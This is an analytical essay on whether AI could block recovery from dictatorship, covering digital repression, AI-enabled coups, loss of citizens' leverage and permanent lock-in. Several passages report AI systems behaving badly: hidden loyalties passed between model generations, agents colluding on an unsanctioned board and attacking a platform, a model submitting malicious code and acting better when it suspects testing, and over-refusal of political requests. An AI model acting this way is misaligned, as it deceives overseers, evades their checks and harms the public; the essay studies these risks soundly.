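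AI may help a regime's opponents less than it helps the police, because commercial models refuse some requests for political criticism. Meta's Oversight Board asked ten of these models for material such as protest flyers. They refused 34 percent of requests about countries that restrict political speech, such as China, Thailand and Saudi Arabia, but only 14 percent about freer ones, even though the researchers ran the tests from Australia, where those restrictions do not apply. Some models refused nothing, so the refusals seem to be a choice that developers can change. People who use Chinese chatbots probably get even less help. A study in PNAS Nexus put 145 sensitive questions to nine models and found that China's DeepSeek gave inaccurate answers 22 percent of the time, while no American model exceeded 10 percent, according to *Inside the Black Box* (2026).

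### Protest in heavily monitored countries

Tunisia's dictatorship had the third-highest digital repression score of roughly ninety regimes in Frantz and colleagues' data, above China's. Protesters brought it down in 2011. Among the twenty highest-scoring regimes, Egypt's also fell in 2011, Sudan's in 2019, and Bangladesh's and Syria's in 2024. Bangladesh's government had cut off the internet during the protests that ended it. But a high score can reflect crude methods such as blocking websites, so these cases are better evidence about shutdowns and filters than about AI.

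China's surveillance is much more advanced, but it did not prevent the protests of November 2022. During the pandemic, an app gave every citizen a green, yellow or red code that determined where they could go. In Henan province, officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that such abuses added to the anger behind the November protests. Protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to search for. The government dropped most of its covid restrictions on 7 December, then detained some of the protesters. The protests helped change a policy but did not threaten the Communist Party's hold on power.

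Iran is a harder case for both sides. The government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, and many women kept breaking it. In January 2026 the largest protests since 1979 spread to all 31 provinces. The cameras didn't prevent them, and security forces and foreign militias put them down with live ammunition. Anastasopoulos and Lian say the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand. The regime survived because it had enough armed men willing to shoot, which Soviet hardliners lacked in 1991.

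State censorship makes protests hard to count. Freedom House, an American organization that monitors political rights, recorded 5,343 acts of dissent in China in 2025, up 44 percent from 2024 (*China Dissent Monitor 2025*). In the second quarter of 2026, its count was 45 percent lower than a year earlier, after a censorship campaign that seems to have halved the number of protest posts on Douyin, China's version of TikTok (*China Dissent Monitor 2026*). Because posts and recorded protests fell by similar amounts, the real number of protests may hardly have changed. The 2025 increase could likewise be partly due to how much the censors let through, so it isn't strong evidence that surveillance is failing.

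### The ruler's information problem

Censors who hide protests from foreign researchers may also hide them from their own government. People who fear punishment conceal what they think, and local officials conceal bad news from their superiors. This lack of information makes rulers more prone to the mistakes that Treisman blames for most transitions to democracy. A technology that let rulers learn what people really thought would close off one of the most common ways out of dictatorship.

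Online complaints can show autocrats which officials are performing badly, so the Chinese authorities often leave complaints about local corruption in place. But when Yang tested AI on Chinese censorship data in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, it became less accurate at deciding what to censor as repression increased, and it did worst during political crises. Frightened people avoid sensitive subjects or use code words, so the training data contain few useful examples of dissent. More data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem. According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), such errors are likely to compound in dictatorships, where few people can openly criticize the system that makes them. A chatbot could mislead a ruler about the public mood in the same way if it had been trained on his own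 newspapers, because it would tend to repeat them.

Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that better AI can never remove the trade-off between pursuing innocent people and missing real opponents. Suppose one person in ten thousand is a real threat, and software classifies people correctly 99 percent of the time. Among a million people, it would catch 99 of the 100 threats but also flag about 10,000 harmless people, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. If the police pursue everyone flagged, they anger thousands of innocent people, and if they raise the threshold for flagging someone, they miss more real opponents.

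They are right that some errors will always remain, but the number of errors matters. A second, independent check of equal accuracy would reduce the 10,000 false alarms to about 100 and still catch 98 of the threats. Today people do most of that checking, which is slow and expensive. Yang's result may not last either. He also found that data from free countries improves an autocracy's censorship software, and large language models have learned from enormous amounts of text from those countries. Law doubts that this helps much with Chinese code words, which look different from anything on foreign platforms. Nobody seems to have repeated Yang's experiment with the strongest current models.

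### How much the recovery rate may have changed

Together, the studies suggest that digital repression makes protest somewhat less common and helps the police choose whom to arrest. It may have no effect on how long regimes last, or it may cut their yearly risk of collapse by about a third. If the larger figure is right and also applies to democratic recovery, the annual recovery rate would fall from 2.3 percent to about 1.5 percent, and half of dictatorships would become democracies within 46 years instead of 30. After a century, 22 percent would still not have become democracies, compared with 10 percent at the higher rate. That would be terrible for the people living under them, but it is far from lock-in. At 1.5 percent a year, about one dictatorship in three million would last a thousand years without an interval of democracy.

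We can't assume that more capable AI will have effects of a similar size. The survival data stop in 2017 and the Chinese data in 2020, before governments had modern language models. The tools in these studies also assisted people rather than replacing them. Human censors decided the difficult cases, analysts sorted through the alarms, and in Iran soldiers and militias did the killing. Several of the limits described here, including the work of checking false alarms, exist because repression still needs so many people, and none of the studies covers a government that could do without them.

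## How advanced AI could block the usual ways back to democracy

Most dictatorships that gave way to democracy did so because people they relied on stopped cooperating. Soldiers refused to shoot, officials refused to hide an election result, or members of the ruling party walked out. Digital surveillance has made such people easier to find, but rulers still need others to arrest them. If advanced AI let machines do the work of soldiers, officials and ordinary workers, a dictator might be able to stay in power even if people refused to cooperate.

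No such state exists, so the evidence comes from history and argument rather than measurement. The argument also has several steps, any of which could be wrong.

### How a few people could seize power

The fullest account of the danger is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. They estimate that an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies by 2030. AI was far from that level when they wrote in April 2025. It has since become much better at programming and hacking, but no army has replaced its soldiers with machines.

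In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how coups work without AI. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so most back whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to make victory look certain, for example by taking over radio stations and announcing that the generals support them. A tenth of the army can be enough if the rest believe everyone else has given in. The plotters then need the rest of society to cooperate. Davidson cites Ghana, where discontent with a military government spread so widely that the officers handed power back.

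The most direct way AI could block a return to democracy is by openly obeying one leader. Forethought's researchers imagine an army that buys robot soldiers during an international crisis. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they follow his orders. The designers train them to obey both him and the law, but nobody settles which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. This could happen without a plot, because most leaders would like obedient systems anyway and it is hard to specify how a machine should act when a president and the courts disagree about what is legal. Davidson thinks American soldiers' loyalty to the constitution now makes an army-backed power grab very unlikely, but current law might allow robots that simply obey the president.

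A hidden loyalty would be harder to notice. The head of an AI company could order AI employees to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation could pass this loyalty to the next, until some of the systems ran military equipment. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims until they can act on them, though Forethought considers such deception basic and easy to discover. The scheme would work only if the company were better at hiding the loyalty than auditors were at finding it. That is most likely if one company is far ahead of the others and has few human staff left who might object.

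Even if governments kept AI out of the army and the civil service, a few people might control much better AI than everyone else. Training costs are rising, AI that does AI research could widen a leading company's advantage, and a government might merge the top projects for security reasons. A company would probably keep the most dangerous abilities from the public and most of its staff, but a chief executive or a president could demand access. That person would have the equivalent of a huge team of strategists, lawyers and hackers that opponents lacked.

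Military machines could turn on a government because their commander orders it, because their developer built in a hidden loyalty, or because someone hacks them. Someone with exclusive access to powerful AI might also build a private robot army in secret. This would require more advanced technology than the other plots, since factories and power supplies are hard to hide even without workers who might talk. None of these plots would require control of a whole army. Davidson thinks a tenth of the machines could be enough if they were loyal to the plotter and the others did nothing during the confusion.

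A head of state could also use AI for the kind of backsliding seen in Hungary and Venezuela. They could use it to plan campaigns, find legal loopholes, prosecute opponents selectively and replace officials who might refuse an order, including those who run elections. This is probably the most likely path, because it needs no robots and elected leaders have often done it without AI.

### When the state no longer needs its people

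A ruler who took power in any of these ways would still depend on citizens to produce the country's wealth. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could end this dependence too. In their view, governments invest in ordinary people because productive people pay taxes and discontented people can threaten a government's hold on power, through votes or revolt. If AI did nearly all valuable work, people would pay little tax, and Drago and Laine expect that better surveillance and armed drones would make revolt much less of a threat.

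Drago and Laine compare this future with *rentier states*, which live mostly on income from a resource such as oil. Oil provides about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. In 2022, rich countries raised on average only 11.5 percent of their revenue from corporate taxes. If that share rose towards the oil states' levels as AI companies replaced workers, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that their theory was coming true.

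Rentier states vary in how well they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog found that credible threats of revolt had pushed Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to build welfare states. Resource money let Oman's ruler look after his people and Equatorial Guinea's ruler neglect his. Both stayed in power, and neither country became a democracy.

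Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it remained one. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not. If AI wealth works the same way, it would do more to prevent recoveries than to cause breakdowns. An established democracy might cope with losing its tax base, while a dictatorship that no longer needed workers would have one less reason to make concessions. This is also a reason to settle the rules early. *Position* (2026) argues for taxing AI use and calls on legislators to act before governments lose their incentive to do so.

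Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, extends this argument to what he calls a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries shared wealth and power partly because they feared riots and strikes. If they had not needed workers, strikes would not have hurt them. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow the family's food and do its housework. The family no longer needs workers, whereas even feudal lords, he points out, needed their peasants. Since nobody buys, sells or earns a wage, the state has nothing to tax.

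Economists and political scientists disagree about why elites gave ordinary people the vote, and the answer affects which kinds of AI matter. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, reviews the evidence and doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason, partly because countries with well-armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. He puts more weight on governments' need for large armies, since most European countries passed universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars, and on employers' need for educated workers. Autonomous weapons would matter most if mass armies won people the vote, while the automation of office work, which is much further along, would matter most if educated workers did.

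All these theories assume that rulers share power because it serves their interests, which Treisman's work on rulers' mistakes calls into question. If he is right, few countries democratized for that reason, so removing rulers' economic reasons to share power would matter less. But citizens may need to strike or refuse to work with the regime to take advantage of a ruler's mistake. The economic argument is therefore stronger as a claim about what opponents could do than about what rulers would choose.

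The argument also assumes that AI will replace nearly all valuable work, which many people doubt. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes optimists who expect most workers to keep their jobs and do them better with AI, and others who expect economic growth to create new kinds of work. Even if AI replaced half of all workers, a strike by the other half could still stop the economy. Citizens would keep some leverage until robots could also drive trucks, repair power lines and unload ships.

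### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that citizens could lose control of the state even if nobody tried to take it from them. Governments would adopt AI because it is cheaper than human officials and because rival countries were adopting it. Each step might look sensible, and public services might well improve. But the state would come to rely on AI companies for revenue, on AI systems for security, and on AI to draft and interpret laws that people could no longer understand. Elections would continue but have less and less effect on what the government did.

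Some obvious remedies could make this worse. If the government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people would be better off, but they would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, since people would stay better off only for as long as they could control the government.

In an interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar describes how this might look in the United States. In this scenario, political parties use AI to choose their candidates, and the AI favours people who approve of the large technology companies. Voters without jobs elect whoever promises the best payments. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people believe.

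A country in this condition could still hold free multiparty elections, so experts who rate democracies might not notice the problem, and V-Dem might still count it as a democracy. Researchers would then have no date of breakdown to measure recovery from, and the opposition would have no dictator to unite against. Some of the worst outcomes could therefore be missing from the statistics researchers would use to look for them.

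Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that such accounts treat people as passive. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the feedback always makes things worse, but new technology has repeatedly provoked organized resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize. Jedlička also expects the effects to differ between countries. The European Union, which protects workers more strongly, may absorb the shock better than the United States.

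The criticism is fair, but the Luddites are an awkward example because they did not stop the looms. Skilled workers also have the most power to resist while employers still need them, so they would have to resist early. Jedlička's point about differences between countries seems stronger. One country might drift into the condition Kulveit and colleagues describe, but the whole world would do so only if very different governments all made similar choices.

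### What would happen to each way out

*Elections* may be the route that AI by itself is least able to close. AI could help a ruler harass rivals and influence voters, but Orbán had reshaped Hungary's media to suit himself and still lost in 2026. Replacing election officials with software would matter more. If government-controlled software registered voters, judged complaints and counted ballots, nobody inside the system could leak the true result. But the ruler would first have to automate the electoral commission, and the opposition would probably notice and protest.

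*Splits in the elite* are dangerous to a ruler because a general who defects may bring troops, and a minister a department. If AI ran the army and the departments, defectors would bring only themselves. But insiders would see this coming, and those about to lose their positions would have good reason to act while their subordinates were still human. A dictator could therefore be most at risk while automating the state. Automation would also create new insiders, such as the engineers who maintain the AI systems and the executives who supply them. A supplier who had built a hidden loyalty into the systems could remove the ruler, but the result would likely be another dictatorship.

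*Soldiers who refuse to fire* are the check that AI threatens most directly. In Moscow in 1991, soldiers refused to storm the parliament building for the hardliners, but machines built to obey the hardliners would have done it. Machines would remove this check only if they could control a city, not only fight on a battlefield, if enough of them obeyed one person, and if the remaining human soldiers stood aside or lost. Some regimes can already do without such machines, as Iran's rulers did in January 2026, when they found enough men willing to shoot. Automation would make the most difference to governments whose soldiers are unreliable, the ones that protests now bring down.

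*Mass protest* works partly by forcing soldiers to choose whether to obey orders to suppress it, so it would lose much of its power if machines replaced them. It also works by making a country hard to run. A general strike would do the government little harm if AI and robots did most of the work, but it would still hurt if they had replaced only office staff. AI could also improve surveillance. Current systems raise more false alarms than the police can check, but AI agents could remove that limit by investigating each one. The police would then find more of the organizers before protests began, so the protests would start smaller.

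*A ruler's death* might change even less than it does now. If AI officials and soldiers obeyed whomever the ruler had named, the successor's rivals would have no forces to fight with. But systems loyal to one person could make succession harder. Someone must have the authority to redirect them when that person dies, and dictators often avoid giving an heir real power because the heir might use it to take over early. If a successor wanted change, as King Juan Carlos did in Spain, obedient machines would help him dismantle the dictatorship.

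*Economic crisis* would be less of a threat to a regime with few human supporters to pay. But an automated regime would still need electricity, computer chips and repairs, and a crisis that cut off those supplies could disable its police and its economy at the same time. The economic pressure would then come from suppliers rather than unpaid officials.

*Foreign pressure* could weaken or strengthen, depending on the country. Forethought's researchers fear that whoever took over the country with the best AI, currently the United States and perhaps later China, might be able to dominate all other countries. Hadshar told Qureshi that Nazi Germany fell because other powers conquered it, and the Soviet Union partly because other powers outcompeted it; a single dominant state would have no rivals able to do either.

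Most dictators would not rule the leading country, however, and many would have to get their AI from American or Chinese firms. Carvalho expects those suppliers to be able to cut them off, which would amount to calling a strike in their countries. A ruler who had replaced his army and civil service with rented machines might depend on his supplier more than any Cold War dictator depended on a superpower. He could reduce this dependence by running downloadable models on his own computers, but he would still need to import chips.

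*Rulers' mistakes* contribute to several of these routes, and better advice might prevent some of those mistakes. Milošević could have learned from an AI system with good polling data that he was about to lose. Von Knebel lists better information and decisions among the advantages AI could give autocrats. But the ruler would still have to ask the question and believe the answer, and overconfident rulers have ignored plenty of good advice from people.

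### What could work the other way

A regime's opponents could use AI too. Hadshar thinks it might help ordinary people coordinate, so that a majority could push for its interests faster than it can now. She also wants legislators, judges and investigative journalists to have the best AI systems, so that the executive isn't alone in having them. A court with a few clerks could then examine thousands of emergency decrees, and a small newspaper could trace where public money went. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) predicts that AI will make it cheaper for citizens to draft laws and force referendums, but warns that synthetic content could erode public trust and debate.

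How much AI helps the opposition depends on their access to it. A functioning democracy can give its courts powerful AI, but a dictator would have no reason to, and he could block foreign chatbots as many autocrats already block websites. Plotters can also use tools that help people coordinate. AI for oppositions is therefore likely to do more to prevent democratic breakdown than to reverse it, unless people inside a dictatorship can run good models on their own computers.

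Competition between AI companies would make exclusive access less likely. If several companies had similar systems, each could help detect another's hacking or hidden loyalties, and no single executive would have a decisive lead. Forethought thinks a coup is much more likely if there is only one leading project. Carvalho notes that after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, advanced AI became more likely to be inexpensive and widely available. That would reduce the biggest companies' political power.

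But cheap AI does not solve the problem of rulers who no longer need their people. Carvalho says this danger does not depend on how concentrated the AI industry is. Cheap AI could even make it worse by letting poorer dictatorships afford to replace their officials and police with AI. Competition between AI companies could protect a democracy from its richest executives and still help dictators elsewhere.

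Developers could also build AI that refuses to help with illegitimate power grabs. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such power grabs have always needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a legal commentary, compares this to the conscientious objection that societies allow soldiers and doctors. If this worked, replacing soldiers with machines would preserve the check that soldiers provide. It might even strengthen that check, because machines have no families to threaten. Copies of one model would also tend to refuse together, whereas a soldier who disobeys has to guess whether others will.

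Copies of a model would also tend to make the same mistakes, so one flaw in training could remove this check everywhere at once. Anthropic says its strictest prohibitions restrict what Claude does but do not require it to stop others. It also accepts that Claude could unknowingly contribute to a disaster, and that new laws could make harmful concentrations of power more likely. A ruler who disliked one company's model could order another or train his own. Armies may not want machines that judge their orders, and Forethought's researchers note that military AI follows instructions and leaves legal questions to human operators. Refusal should therefore work best during an attempt to seize power, before the plotter can choose the machines and write the laws.

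Slow adoption of AI and robots would leave the old checks on power in place for longer. Armies buy new technology cautiously, voters may resist it, and robots are further behind than software. Forethought's researchers cite an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which mass production could cut to less than $1, but robots that match people at every task still need major technical advances. Competition between states could shorten the delay, and the researchers think a war or a crisis could lead armies to skip safety checks.

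The order in which AI replaces different kinds of workers matters as well as the speed. AI agents can already do a good deal of office and software work, while robots cannot do most of what soldiers and labourers do. Governments may therefore be able to do without many of their officials and office workers years before they can do without soldiers. During those years, a ruler could ignore leaks from the ministries and strikes in the banks, but he would still need soldiers to clear protesters from the streets.

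### More breakdowns or fewer recoveries?

AI could cause more democracies to fail, fewer to recover, or both. The table gives the likely effect of each mechanism. These are judgements, because nobody has data on most of the mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Effect on breakdowns | Effect on recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| One group has much better AI than everyone else | More, since it can outplay courts and rivals | Fewer, but only while its lead lasts |
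| Hidden loyalties | More | Little, and they could later threaten the new ruler |
| Soldiers and officials replaced by obedient AI | More | Far fewer, since most routes need someone to refuse |
| The state no longer needs workers or their taxes | Somewhat more, mainly in weak democracies | Fewer, since strikes lose their force |
| AI for oppositions, courts and journalists | Fewer | Slightly more, if the regime cannot block it |
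| Several competing suppliers | Fewer | Little, and cheap AI may help dictators replace staff |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Fewer | Little, since rulers can change the law or the AI |
| Slow adoption | Fewer for now | The old routes stay open for longer |

The protections in the lower half of the table mostly work before a democracy breaks down. Courts, competing companies and machines that refuse orders all depend on laws and choices that a dictator could change once in power. The most serious threat to recovery is obedient AI in the army and the civil service, and after a breakdown only slow adoption would do much to reduce that threat.

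A simple model shows why AI's effects on breakdown and recovery need separate treatment. Suppose that a fraction *b* of democracies break down each year and a fraction *r* of dictatorships recover. The long-run share of countries that are dictatorships is then *b* / (*b* + *r*). If *b* is 1 percent, an invented figure, and *r* is 2.3 percent, the postwar rate, that share is 30 percent. If AI either doubled the breakdown rate or halved the recovery rate, the share would rise to 47 percent.

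Doubling the rate at which democracies break down would lead to about as many dictatorships in any given year as halving the rate at which they recover, but people would experience the two differently. If the breakdown rate doubled, the average democracy would last 50 years instead of 100, and the average dictatorship would still last 43. If the recovery rate halved, the average democracy would still last 100 years, but the average dictatorship would last 87, longer than most people live.

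The difference grows much larger as the recovery rate approaches zero. If no dictatorship ever recovered, the long-run share of dictatorships would be 100 percent at any breakdown rate above zero. At a breakdown rate of 1 percent a year, half of the world's democracies would be gone after 69 years and nearly two-thirds after a century. If some dictatorships did recover, there would always be some democracies, even with frequent breakdowns.

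## Whether AI could make a dictatorship permanent

If AI made recovery from dictatorship ten times less likely each year, dictatorships would still not be permanent. At an annual recovery rate of 2 percent, close to the postwar average, the survival formula gives a mean duration of 50 years. At 0.2 percent, the mean rises to 500 years, longer than any modern regime has lasted. But only about one in seven such dictatorships would survive a thousand years, and only about one in 500 million would survive ten thousand.

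| Annual recovery rate | Mean duration | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 2 in a billion | Practically zero |
| 0.2% | 500 years | 14% | Practically zero |
| 0.02% | 5,000 years | 82% | Practically zero |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 million years | 99.9% | 37% |

A dictatorship with a constant yearly risk of falling, however small, eventually falls. A regime has a chance of lasting forever only if its risk keeps shrinking, and quickly enough that the yearly risks over the whole future add up to a finite total. If they add up to 0.2, the chance that it never falls is exp(−0.2), or about 82 percent. If the total grows without limit, however slowly, the chance is zero.

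A dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe without lasting forever. An early version of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes Ord's test of whether entering the regime closed off almost all of humanity's potential. A dictatorship that lasted until some outside force destroyed humanity would meet this test. One that eventually fell and left humanity's chances intact would be only "a dark age in our story".

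### Five thousand years without democracy

For most of history the annual recovery rate was close to zero everywhere. Garfinkel (2021) points out in *Is democracy a fad?* that states first appeared about five thousand years ago, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the past two centuries. A few small states, most famously in Greece, had democratic features for a couple of hundred years and then lost them. Other trends as long as the modern rise of democracy have also reversed. Witch-hunting, for example, spread quickly through Europe after 1500, killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people, and had almost vanished by the early 1700s.

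Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, explains the rise of democracy with Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory of why elites accept it. Landowners had good reason to fear voters, who could split up estates without ruining the land. Industrialists had less to fear, because splitting up a car factory would probably wreck it, and its owner could threaten to build the next one abroad. They also benefited from public schools, which trained their workers, and had more to lose from unrest than landowners did.

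Full automation would reverse much of this. Strikes would lose their force, as Drago and Laine also argue, and elites would have more to lose from elections. If most people lived on welfare payments and a few on investments, voters might well demand radical redistribution, which would be easier to carry out than dividing a factory. Garfinkel thinks we may be living in a brief period between industrialization and widespread automation when democracy happens to flourish. Von Knebel likewise thinks modern democracy arose from unusual conditions that may not last.

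Garfinkel puts the chance at about four in five that a substantially smaller share of people will live under proper democracy in a thousand years than today, assuming that at least a million people still exist and largely govern themselves. He warns against taking this estimate too seriously. One good reason for caution is that it compares the spread of democracy with other two-century trends, and nobody has counted how many of those reversed. He notes himself that the spread of Christianity and Islam has not.

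Democracy may also be easier to keep than to create. Once generals are used to obeying elected governments and parties are used to losing elections, they have already made the hardest concessions. Garfinkel doubts that such habits could last for centuries after the conditions that produced them had gone. Norway's democracy has survived oil wealth, but only for decades so far.

Even if he is right, his argument shows that democracy could become rare again, not that any one dictatorship would be permanent. Ancient dynasties often overthrew one another. The long period without democracy also ended, when industrialization changed the conditions that had kept the recovery rate near zero. A forecaster in the year 1000 would have seen no reason to expect that. A permanent dictatorship would have to suppress ordinary opposition and also prevent changes as large as industrialization.

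### The argument for true permanence

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who had argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, called lock-in a weak point of his case. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, he described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and said no in-depth technical report supported it.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made a fuller case in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of mental work that people do. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed goals exactly, and to build institutions that pursue those goals for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions. They claim that this would be possible, not that it is likely. The philosopher William MacAskill restates and extends their argument in Forethought's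 *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

Societies have always changed, but MacAskill argues that they could stop, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. Societies have kept changing because rulers die, children disagree with their parents, inventions and disasters upset plans, and outsiders interfere. If a ruler could stop all of these, the past would be a poor guide to the future.

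*Goals can be stored and copied without error.* This is the best supported of the four, because computers already do it. Suppose each copy of an AI system has an independent 1 percent chance of being damaged each year, and engineers compare all the copies annually and restore damaged ones to the majority version. With three copies, the chance that most are damaged in the same year is about 3 in 10,000. With eleven, it is less than one in two billion. Human institutions have no comparable way to preserve their goals, since each generation of judges or party members reads the founders' words in its own way.

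*AI can enforce the goals.* MacAskill imagines a dominant power that wants to make a constitution permanent. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it, then puts the AGI in charge of the state or builds all military and police machines to obey the constitution. It also stores a copy of the original AGI. The working systems have to keep learning as the world changes, which might alter their goals, so the stored copy can be reloaded to check them. MacAskill compares this to letting the US Supreme Court summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. No government has such a system, and MacAskill relies on forecasts for when AGI might arrive. When he wrote in August 2025, forecasts on the site Metaculus put the chance of AGI at 77 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2100.

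AI could remove the limits that ageing and succession place on a dictatorship. Dictators have long tried to extend their lives. According to the current version of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Kim Il-sung of North Korea had blood transfusions from young people, and Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions on research that reportedly produced only a liquid yogurt drink. MacAskill thinks AGI could lead to medicine that stops ageing, or to digital copies of people. He imagines a Stalin who had uploaded his mind and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The argument doesn't depend on either of these speculative technologies, because an AI could keep pursuing the ruler's goals after his death.

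A permanent dictatorship might not need much repression. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose preferences someone has chosen, and parents or governments may one day be able to choose children's preferences too. A ruler who knew that no subject would ever want to rebel would not need surveillance.

*No outsider can interfere.* A world government would have no outside rivals, and a single dominant country would have none strong enough to threaten it. MacAskill thinks an AI-driven surge in technology could well make one country or alliance dominant. This premise has the least support from history, since no state has ever come close to ruling the world.

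MacAskill does not think a ruler would need all of this at the start. A world government that was likely to survive ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". But doubling the horizon would not make the regime permanent if the risk of falling stayed the same at every stage. With a 10 percent risk each time, the regime would have a 35 percent chance of getting through ten stages, which take just over ten thousand years, but no chance of lasting for ever. If the risk instead halved at each stage, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, the chance that it never fell would be about 81 percent. The ruler would therefore have to become much better at staying in power with each stage, and AI would have to keep providing the improvements.

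### Could a ruler trust the AI?

All of this assumes that the enforcing AI has the goal its makers intended. AI agents' conduct in 2026 suggests that developers cannot yet guarantee that. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

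The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem that month, when a Claude model it was testing submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often described attacking as harmful when asked separately.

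Both incidents matter for how a ruler would check an AI's loyalty. MacAskill's method uses one copy of an AI to check others, which fails if the copies cooperate against the ruler, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in ways nobody had approved. A ruler might also question the AI, but the Claude results suggest that a model's stated values can be a poor guide to its actions. Another test might be to stage a fake rebellion. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their good behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks.

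A long record of loyalty would not prove that an AI will stay loyal either. An AI with a 3 percent chance of failing each year would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting through a century without failing. A hundred perfect years would therefore rule out only yearly risks above about 3 percent, and a regime meant to last a million years needs a risk tens of thousands of times lower. Testing many copies in simulated crises would add evidence, but copies tend to share the same flaws. The ruler would probably need some way to read an AI's goals directly from its internal workings. MacAskill assumes progress of this kind when he discusses AI-enforced treaties between countries.

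Methods for verifying an AI system's loyalty may improve, and AI could speed up that progress, so the failures of 2026 don't show that verification will still be impossible in 2060. A ruler might also rely on AI systems without verifying them, as rulers today rely on generals whose loyalty they can't verify. Some of those rulers stay in power for decades.

If the AI enforcing a dictatorship turned on its ruler, the AI could end up ruling instead, and its rule might be just as hard to end. MacAskill expects that an AI that disempowered humanity would probably build a growing civilization of its own. Research that makes AI reliably pursue the goals its developers choose would prevent such a takeover, but it would also make a dictator's AI more dependable.

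### Disagreements, second thoughts and new inventions

In MacAskill's example, a single power makes one constitution permanent, but many dictatorships are run by groups. To make their rule permanent, the members of a group would have to agree on rules that none of them could change later. A split in the elite threatens a regime mainly while members of the elite still command troops, so disagreement is more likely to prevent a permanent dictatorship than to end one.

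A ruler who lived for ever could still change his mind. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might later give up power or think harder about his values. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance each year would add up to 63 percent over a thousand years. To remove that chance, the ruler would have to give up his right to amend the constitution, and few dictators would want to be unable to correct their own mistakes. MacAskill also suggests that people may become able to edit their own beliefs. A zealot could then choose to be certain of his religion for ever, whatever the evidence.

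MacAskill doubts that dictators would change their minds, because they never have to listen to anyone who disagrees. He also thinks the people most likely to become world dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. Treisman's finding that rulers did not intend most democratizations gives his doubts some support. But over a million years, even very rare changes of mind would be enough to end a regime whose ruler was free to act on them.

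The constitution would also have to cover situations its authors never imagined. The stored AI could always rule on them, but the founder might have hated some of its rulings. Stability requires only that the rulings be consistent, so many generations later the regime could be perfectly stable and only loosely related to what he wanted.

New inventions might give opponents weapons or ways to communicate that the regime did not foresee. A national dictator who banned research would fall behind other countries, but a world dictator could ban it at little risk, or let only his own AI do it. In the long term, MacAskill expects this threat to fade at technological maturity, when there would be few major discoveries left to make. Until then, any regime would be exposed to surprises, especially in the early decades, when technology would be changing fastest.

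### One country or the whole world

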